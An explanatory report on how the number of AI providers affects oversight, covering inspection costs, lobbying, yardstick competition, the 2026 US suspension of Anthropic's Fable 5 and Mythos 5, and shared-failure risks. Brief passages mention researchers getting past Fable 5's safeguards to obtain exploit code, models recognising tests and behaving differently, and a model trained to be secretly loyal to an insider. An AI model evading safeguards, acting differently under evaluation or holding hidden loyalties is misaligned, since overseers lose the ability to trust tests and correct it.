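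The scheme saves work because each compute provider typically serves several AI companies, and there are far fewer compute providers big enough for frontier work than there are banks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, so three sets of records could cover a large number of AI companies, including small ones. If sixty sovereign providers each used a different domestic data centre, the supervisor would have to deal with sixty record keepers as well as the sixty providers themselves. Some evasion would also become easier, because a developer could move a partly trained model from one data centre to another, and neither operator would know the total computing power used unless they shared their records.

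Having only a few compute providers helps a supervisor only if those providers cooperate. An American authority could legally require Amazon to cooperate, but a Kenyan one would probably depend on Amazon's goodwill or an agreement with Washington. Heim and colleagues write that oversight through compute providers depends on many countries adopting it, since AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight. Their case study was a 2023 American executive order that called for compute providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

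The proposal by Heim and colleagues would leave gaps even where governments cooperate. Google both rents out chips and trains its own models, so it would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover such internal use, but a supervisor would need its own way to check the records. The proposal also deliberately leaves out small customers by concentrating on workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This would cover a company training a frontier model but miss many companies that fine-tune or host one.

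### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Having few frontier developers also makes it easier for them to coordinate when they find something dangerous. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer methods that use different mathematics.

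In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said they had promptly informed the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

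Two companies and one government can keep a secret of this kind for a while. If sixty developers in twenty countries had models capable of the same discovery, each one that made it would have to recognise the danger, know which authority to tell, and stay quiet while officials prepared a response. If just one published its results for the prestige, the discovery would no longer be secret, even if all the others had stayed quiet.

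The case is better evidence about coordination than about inspection, though, because the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies, not from an inspector. Having few companies also did not prevent confusion among officials. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the NSA issued its own notice describing "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

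The Rupture Brief's more basic objection is that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The joint statement mentions only the American government. Other governments may have heard privately, but a supervisor in Brazil or Germany had no evident right to be told, even though hospitals and banks there may well use the affected methods.

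The companies do not seem to expect the secret to last. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they have moved up their own switch to newer cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Defenders had some extra time to prepare because there were few capable developers, and that advantage will shrink as others catch up.

### Lighter inspections for some providers

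The calculation of 120 person-years assumes that every company gets the same deep inspection, but a sensible supervisor would inspect some less deeply. METR already works at different depths. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days of access to the model to run a few tests of its own.

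A supervisor could give most of the sixty companies a lighter assessment like METR's and save the long visits for the few with the most capable models. That would remove much of the cost. But METR's assessment was possible because Anthropic had already run hundreds of tests and had staff who could explain the results. A small company that has fine-tuned someone else's model may have very little to hand over. The supervisor would then have to do the testing itself or accept having less evidence.

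The supervisor also has to know which companies need the deeper inspection. Market share is a poor guide, because a host with 1 percent of the market or less might be running Kimi K3, the Chinese model with hacking abilities. Sorting companies by the models they run makes more sense, since hosts with copies of the same open-weight model need only one thorough test between them. The supervisor would still have to confirm that each host was running the model it claimed to run and had not removed the safeguards. Those checks take much less work than a four-month visit, but the supervisor has to make them at every company and repeat them whenever a company changes its model.

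### Automatic and shared tests

Automated tests can lower the cost further, because a supervisor can use the same tests on every model and share them with others. After the British and American testing bodies published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, every other country with a host running the model could use the results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

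Apollo Research doubts that such tests are enough. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished version of a model could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

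This is a strong argument for sending people into the companies that train frontier models, but it applies less to the companies that a sovereign market would mostly add. A host that trains no models has no half-finished ones to investigate, so testing the finished model can cover more of what a supervisor needs to know. Models that recognise tests are a problem everywhere, though. Supervisors also still need to look at each company's procedures, because a shared test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack doesn't establish whether a particular host in Nairobi would notice a customer using it for one.

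Automatic tests therefore let a supervisor learn what a model can do with almost no extra work for each additional host of that model. They help much less with learning how each host behaves. When a developer has its own closed model, the supervisor still has to negotiate access before it can run most tests.

### More countries, more supervisors

If the sixty companies were spread evenly over twenty countries, each national supervisor would have three to inspect, as many as in the concentrated market. It would then be unfair to compare this with a single overstretched supervisor. Governments that pay for a national AI company can presumably also pay to have it inspected, and a domestic supervisor may get access more easily than a foreign one.

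However, twenty supervisors would have to pay F twenty times, since each would need its own trained staff, tests and secure computers unless they pooled them. Finding qualified evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to assess frontier models, understand how tests go wrong, and have no stake in the company, and few seem to qualify. When Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the richest companies in the field, looked for outside evaluators in the same autumn, both chose METR.

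The inspection work would also be unevenly divided. A country whose three companies all host foreign open-weight models could do most of its inspection with shared tests and some visits. The United States would still have most of the frontier developers, and inspecting them would be as slow and difficult as before. New supervisors in other countries could do very little of that work, because they have no power to enter a laboratory in California.

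## How can dependence on a few providers weaken oversight?

A supervisor with three companies to inspect can look closely at each, but may find it hard to act on what it learns. If every hospital in a country uses one company's model, an order to shut down the model would also shut down the hospitals' AI assistants. Both the company and the ministers who would have to defend the order would know this.

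Dependence can also do harm long before anyone considers such an order. Companies that a state cannot do without may gain influence over its rules. The supervisor may have to rely on a company's own account of its models, with no similar company for comparison and few outsiders who know enough to contradict that account.

### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when companies come to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise consult experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

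There is good evidence that concentration leads to more lobbying, though it comes from American business in general. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) studied two decades of mergers. After merging, companies spent 15 to 35 percent more on lobbying, or an extra $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical company. The increase lasted, and it was largest among big companies and in already concentrated industries. They found weaker evidence of a link between mergers and campaign donations.

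Suppose a looser testing rule would save an industry $30 million a year, and lobbying for it would cost $2 million. One of three equal companies would save $10 million, so it might pay for the lobbying alone. One of thirty would save only $1 million, so it would rather someone else paid. Cowgill and colleagues add that price competition makes lobbying even less attractive. Three companies might keep the saving, but thirty would pass much of it on to their customers as they undercut each other.

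Small companies can partly overcome this problem by lobbying through a trade association. But the study found that trade associations also lobbied more after mergers, so concentration seems to increase lobbying by both companies and trade associations. The study measured only spending on lobbying, which doesn't guarantee that a company gets the rules it wants.

AI companies' lobbying is growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

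Bryson, who writes on AI governance, argues that concentrated power makes regulatory capture easier and that differences between countries' rules can be useful. A company that has won over one government still has to win over the others. This is a reason to have several independent supervisors, but a country can have its own supervisor without having its own AI company. A national AI company may create another form of capture if the government that funds it is reluctant to restrain it.

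### The 2026 American elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether AI money could decide who writes the rules. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such money, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the vote. Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to groups that do not disclose their donors.

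Much of this money was on opposing sides. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorted the main groups by what they wanted.

| Group | Main sources of money | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
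| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI super PAC Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. He thinks they will probably pass a strong law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models,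 though it would need the president's signature.

The industry's election spending had poor results, but it is hard to tell how much voters were reacting to AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates that Leading the Future backed in close races were Republicans, so Gage warns that the effect of money is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records in favour of AI. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of winning Republicans with similar records. Leading the Future's side was also outspent, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million according to Gage's figures.

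A group can also gain influence even if its candidates lose the close races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups spread money across races their candidates were sure to win, partly to reward loyalty to the industry. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. That spending probably changed no results, but the winners will sit in Congress knowing who supported them. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

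The industry group may already have helped defeat one opponent. In June it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, even though Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get a friendlier candidate.

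Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception. Because at least two rich developers disagreed, none could speak for the whole industry, which is a point in favour of having several providers rather than one. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules, since heavy requirements can entrench large companies.

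The election is weaker evidence about countries that import their AI. A Kenyan or British minister does not have to worry about an American super PAC, but may worry that a company will withdraw a service, or shelve an investment as OpenAI did with Stargate UK. If a minister weakened a rule to avoid that risk, lobbying records and election results would not show it.

### What a provider chooses to show

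A supervisor that depends on one developer also depends on it for information. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) notes that frontier developers often know more than their customers about how they test models, which results they would treat as dangerous, and how training is going. Even METR, which had staff working inside Anthropic, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

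According to one theory of "information capture", rich companies gain an advantage by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

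Companies therefore do not seem to be overwhelming officials with studies, at least in public consultations. Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to public comments, which they say give little support to the theory. Counting citations misses private meetings and unpublished test results that only the developer has. Citing more sources also may not bring more influence. Earlier research they review found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules in other fields.

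Supervisors have less power over an AI provider that withholds information when they have few alternatives to it. If a health ministry's only supplier refuses to hand over its test records, the ministry has to accept an incomplete answer or do without the service. With thirty suppliers, the ministry can stop buying from the one that refuses, which gives the others a reason to cooperate. Even a developer with fifty employees knows things about its model that its supervisor does not, however, and all thirty could withhold the same kind of information.

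This advantage disappears if the thirty suppliers all resell the same closed model, because none of them has the developer's records. The advantage is larger if they run open-weight models, because evaluators can test those models without the developer's help.

Wang proposes dividing authority to address the information gap. Developers know their models best, but they know little about a particular hospital's contracts, legal duties and approval procedures. Wang would leave developers with strong control over the release of dangerous models, and give the organisation using a model the final say over important actions and the duty to keep records of them. Wang works for the company Ond Holdings, and the paper recommends a particular system for keeping such records. Still, the general approach would give a domestic supervisor evidence that a foreign developer doesn't control. That evidence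 would cover how people use the model, but not the developer's unreleased models.

### Judging one company by another

A supervisor can sometimes learn what a company is capable of by looking at its competitors. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) explains how regulators could use this method on monopolies. If a water company is the only supplier in its area and the regulator sets a price that just covers its costs, the company has little reason to reduce them, because its price would fall too. The regulator may not know how much cheaper the service could be.

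Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies. With n companies, the simplest version sets company i's price at the average cost of all the others:

p_i = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (n − 1)

Suppose four water companies serve different areas and each spends $10 per customer. If one of them cuts its cost to $8, its price stays at $10 and it keeps the extra $2. The other three have the same incentive. Once all four have cut their costs to $8, the price customers pay falls to $8. Shleifer found that under this scheme each company cuts its costs by the amount that is best for society. The regulator does not need to know in advance how low costs can go.

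An AI supervisor would care less about costs than about, for example, how quickly a company notices a customer using its model for hacking. A sole supplier could claim that no one can do it in less than a week. If three similar companies do it in an hour, the supervisor has good reason to ask why a fourth takes a week. Similarly, because Anthropic had given the outside evaluator METR employee-like access, observers had a standard for judging OpenAI's more restricted pilot.

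The companies have to be comparable for this to work. Shleifer's scheme can allow for differences that the regulator can observe, and he noted that it resembled how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, paid hospitals. Medicare grouped patients by diagnosis, so that a hospital treating difficult cases did not look wasteful beside one treating easy ones. An AI regulator could group companies by the models they run and what customers use them for, since it would make little sense to compare a frontier developer's record on hacking with that of a company whose model translates cantonal documents.

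Hosts of the same open-weight model would be unusually easy to compare. If ten companies run the same model for hospitals and one has far more privacy breaches, the cause is probably something that company does. A market of many small providers could help the supervisor a great deal to find such problems. But comparing the hosts would not reveal a fault in the model itself, because all ten would have it, and the supervisor might even mistake it for normal behaviour.

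The companies also have to act independently. If the four water companies agreed to keep their costs at $10, the regulator would not know that $8 was possible. AI companies could similarly agree to cap the access they give safety evaluators. Such an agreement is generally harder to keep among thirty companies than among three. Even without an agreement, companies can end up with the same practices by copying each other or hiring the same evaluators.

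Safety is also harder to measure than the cost of water. A supervisor that judged companies by how many incidents they reported would reward those that looked less carefully for them. It would need to check some of the figures itself, so it would again face the cost of inspecting many companies.

A handful of independent companies may provide most of the benefit of comparison. If their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n results has a standard error of σ/√n. Four companies therefore give half the error of one, and each further halving takes four times as many companies, and about four times as many inspections if the supervisor has to visit them all. Going from one frontier developer to four would improve comparison much more than going from thirty to thirty-three.

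### Who could expose misconduct?

Competitors can also informally monitor one another. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine proposals to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They worry that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. For instance, someone inside the project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover it.

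They expect a merger to concentrate power in other ways. The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no Western competitor would push it to sell its best models to everyone else. It would probably also work more closely with the American government, since officials would have only one project to deal with. In the worst case, a small group could use its exclusive access to the most advanced systems to seize power permanently.

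However, a single project would have no Western competitors to race. Companies in a race may neglect safety or refuse to slow down when their systems become dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging projects would help as much as it seems, because regulation could also restrain the race and competition sometimes improves safety. Competitors may examine each other's systems, or publish safety research to look responsible.

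The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to slow down later. But it might also lead China to merge its own projects and speed up, while the American project became slower and more bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might then find it politically difficult to pause.

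The note also reaches no conclusion about information security (protecting models from theft). A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more valuable target, and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. The American government could instead require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them.

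Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they call the overall question "very unclear". They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to slow a race between companies, or if China sped up less than they expect. They also consider a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals less likely than many other researchers do, and someone who thinks it more likely might prefer the merger. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

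The note compares one frontier project with several. It does not show that dozens would be better than several, or that a country should add thirty small providers to the few frontier developers it already uses. Two of the note's arguments weaken as the number of providers grows. A government that can secure four companies' models may not be able to secure forty, and a company that only resells someone else's model adds few people who could find a secret loyalty in it.

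National developers may be more useful here than hosts or resellers, even when their models are well behind the frontier. People who have trained a model from scratch, as the Swiss and South Korean teams have, probably understand better than most officials where a foreign developer could be hiding something. They could advise a supervisor or test open-weight models for it.

### Rules instead of competitors

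A government could leave the industry concentrated and restrain it with rules. Forethought describes what this might involve for a single project. The project would have to be open about its models' capabilities and risks, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Many other companies could fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them.

Hadshar and Davidson answer that such measures would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to withdraw. A company with competitors has to keep improving its products whether or not a politician still insists on it. A single project might ignore its restrictions once it was powerful enough, and they had not seen a plan they thought would prevent this. Rules can also disappear for ordinary political reasons, as the 2023 executive order on compute providers did when the presidency changed hands.

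Many sovereign AI markets already look rather like the arrangement in which many companies fine-tune one project's models. If thirty local companies sell adapted versions of a closed foreign model, they can compete with each other only as long as its developer lets them use it. Open-weight models give them more protection, though the developer can stop releasing new ones.

A government may be able to end competition from national AI companies as easily as it can withdraw a rule. If a company survives on subsidies and public contracts, a new government can stop paying for it or let a larger foreign company buy it.

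## Does adding providers limit the damage when one fails or is switched off?

A country with several AI providers can rely on the others if it loses one, as long as the same cause does not affect them too. In June 2026, a letter from one government to one company caused users in every country to lose the service.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

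Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown within about seven hours of the letter's arrival. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

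Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote to the government that the models were good at finding flaws, though "not uniquely good".

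Officials described the decision differently. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a senior White House official who called the order a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Others suspected a grudge. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use.

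The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about misuse. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

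### An order nobody could read

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to particular customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

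Several departments review each export licence application. Kessler told Congress that a letter of this kind did not need the same review, and this one did not get it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic made a similar argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), agreeing that governments should be able to block unsafe models but saying they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

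Politicians abroad were mainly worried about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had lost access to a model they were testing. Stanford FSI notes that the episode also drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but that the international reaction was mostly about an American "kill switch".

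Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to a reported flaw with the only tool it had, and that it could pressure its allies in ways that do less damage to American companies. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital loses the model whatever Washington intended. Reiners also reports that the European Union (EU) later asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get it.

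### What if thirty companies had held the weights?

The order led to a worldwide shutdown in seven hours, about as good a result as a supervisor trying to stop a dangerous model could hope for. Its weakness was that other governments had no say in it and could not check the reasons for it. Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for foreign officials, so those governments' own testers may have lost access too, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

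Both the speed and the lack of outside control resulted from one American company controlling all access to the model. If the thirty domestic companies in the earlier example had also been reselling Fable 5, the letter would have ended all thirty services at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were in roughly this position, since all three offered Fable 5 through their clouds and had to wait for Anthropic to restore it.

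If the thirty companies had instead held copies of the weights in their own data centres, the letter would not have reached them directly. The American government could have stopped Anthropic from sending updates, and it could have threatened to withhold chips, but each company or its government would have decided whether to comply. Most of the hospitals would probably have kept their assistants.

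That would have been a good outcome if the order was a mistake, as Anthropic's tests suggest. But suppose the model had been helping criminals break into hospitals. If each of the thirty companies had a 95 percent chance of shutting down within a day, and they decided independently, the chance that all thirty would do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. Having more separate copies makes it harder for an order to shut the model down everywhere, whether the order is mistaken or justified.

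If Anthropic's tests are right, the order could not remove the capability from the world even in June, because anyone who wanted the exploit code in Amazon's report could still have got it from Kimi K2.7. Such an order therefore achieves most when the model it covers is far ahead of anything other companies and countries offer.

Customers who lost Fable 5 could also switch to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or a model from OpenAI, so most people could keep working, with some loss of quality for less than three weeks. But the best substitutes were American too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A single government could therefore cut a foreign hospital off from both companies' newest models, even if the hospital had contracts with both.

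### Three providers with a shared weakness

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several apparently separate systems. Even if only a small share of failures are of this kind, they can remove most of the benefit of having backups.

Suppose a hospital can use any of three AI providers, and each is out of service 2 percent of the time, or about a week a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is

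0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

which comes to about four minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's failures have a cause that hits all three together, such as a fault in a cloud they all rent. The shared cause alone takes out all three 0.2 percent of the time. If q is the share of time each provider is down, β the shared fraction of its failures and n the number of providers, the chance that all are down is approximately

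P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With three providers, this gives 0.002 + 0.018³, or about 0.002. That is about 250 times the figure for independent failures and amounts to about 17.5 hours a year without any AI service.

| Number of providers | Time with no service, if no failures are shared | If a hundredth are shared | If a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 hours a year | 175 hours | 175 hours |
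| 2 | 3.5 hours | 5.2 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 1.8 hours | 17.6 hours |
| 30 | Practically none | 1.8 hours | 17.5 hours |

The 2 percent and the one-tenth shared fraction are invented, but the pattern holds for other small values. When a tenth of failures are shared, a second provider still helps a great deal, but further providers add almost nothing. A hospital with three providers would gain far more by reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth than by adding twenty-seven more providers.

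The calculation also assumes that the hospital can switch at once. If it can't, having many providers still limits how many hospitals lose service together, but small failures become routine. With thirty independent providers, each down 2 percent of the time, at least one is down about 45 percent of the time. A supervisor would face fewer national emergencies but would need to learn about many more local incidents.

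### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about fourteen and a half hours. The Express Tribune's *Amazon cloud glitch causes global disruption* (2025) lists the AI search company Perplexity, the messaging service Signal and several British banks among those affected. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Amazon cloud outage takes down many online services around the world*, the outage tracker DownDetector received more than 11 million reports of problems at over 2,500 companies.

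The fault was in a system that Amazon had built with backups. Computers find an online service by looking up its name in a directory of numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program writes new versions of the address list for DynamoDB, a large database service, and three copies of another program install them. The copies run in separate locations, "redundantly and fully independently".

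That night, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it finished, so it replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted that one. This left DynamoDB's main entry in the directory with no addresses. The automatic system couldn't repair the entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

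Using three locations protected Amazon against a fire or power cut at one of them, but not against a flaw in the software that all three used. The flaw could cause this failure only when two copies of the software ran at the same time, so a system with one copy could not have failed this way.

The engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other Amazon services had depended on the database, and a backlog kept customers from starting new servers normally until the afternoon. For about an hour and a half, users of an Amazon data analysis service worldwide could not log in with one common type of account, because the software checked those accounts in Virginia. A sovereign AI provider could keep all its data in Frankfurt and still be exposed to this kind of failure.

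Competing AI developers can share a supplier without their customers knowing. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which helps deliver about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT and reportedly Anthropic's Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about five and a half hours. A company that paid for Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have found both unavailable.

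Large suppliers have some advantages when they fail. Amazon's engineers located the fault in 50 minutes. The company then turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem, which protected all its customers at once, and it published a detailed account of the failure. Thirty small cloud companies with their own software would not all share this flaw, but each would have its own flaws and fewer engineers to find them. If small companies fail much more often than Amazon, some customers who switch to them would have more downtime in total, even though fewer customers would lose service at the same moment.

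### When everyone uses the same algorithm

A provider can also fail while its service is running, by giving wrong answers. If thirty companies adapt the same base model, their models may all give the same wrong answer to a question. Researchers call this uniformity algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, even when it is more accurate than what it replaced. The analogy suggests that a shared algorithm is dangerous only when something unusual happens.

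In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can make its own private ranking or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available. If both use the algorithm and it has overrated someone, the second firm has to take the next name on the same faulty list. If they use private rankings, the second firm's separate ranking may correct the first firm's mistake.

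The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because more good candidates are then left. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the humans that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does, even though the two firms together would make better hires if both relied on people.

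Suppose, for example, that two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent when both use private rankings. The average total value of the two people hired falls from 2.48 to 2.47.

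That loss is very small, and an algorithm much better than people would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss can be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model.

The result also depends on firms competing for the same people, so it does not apply directly to hospitals that use AI to read scans. But an independent second look is valuable there too. A patient who asks another hospital for a second opinion gains little if both hospitals use the same model and their doctors accept its answer.

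### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

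Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A supervisor could use such comparisons to look for undisclosed shared base models. A close match would be a good reason to ask the companies whether their models have a common origin, though it would not prove that they do.

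Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers used a variety of language models to rank applicants, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be due to error.

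Researchers dispute how much of this agreement is monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer choice, most of the extra agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than expected. But researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement. They found more when they used other companies' models as well to estimate difficulty.

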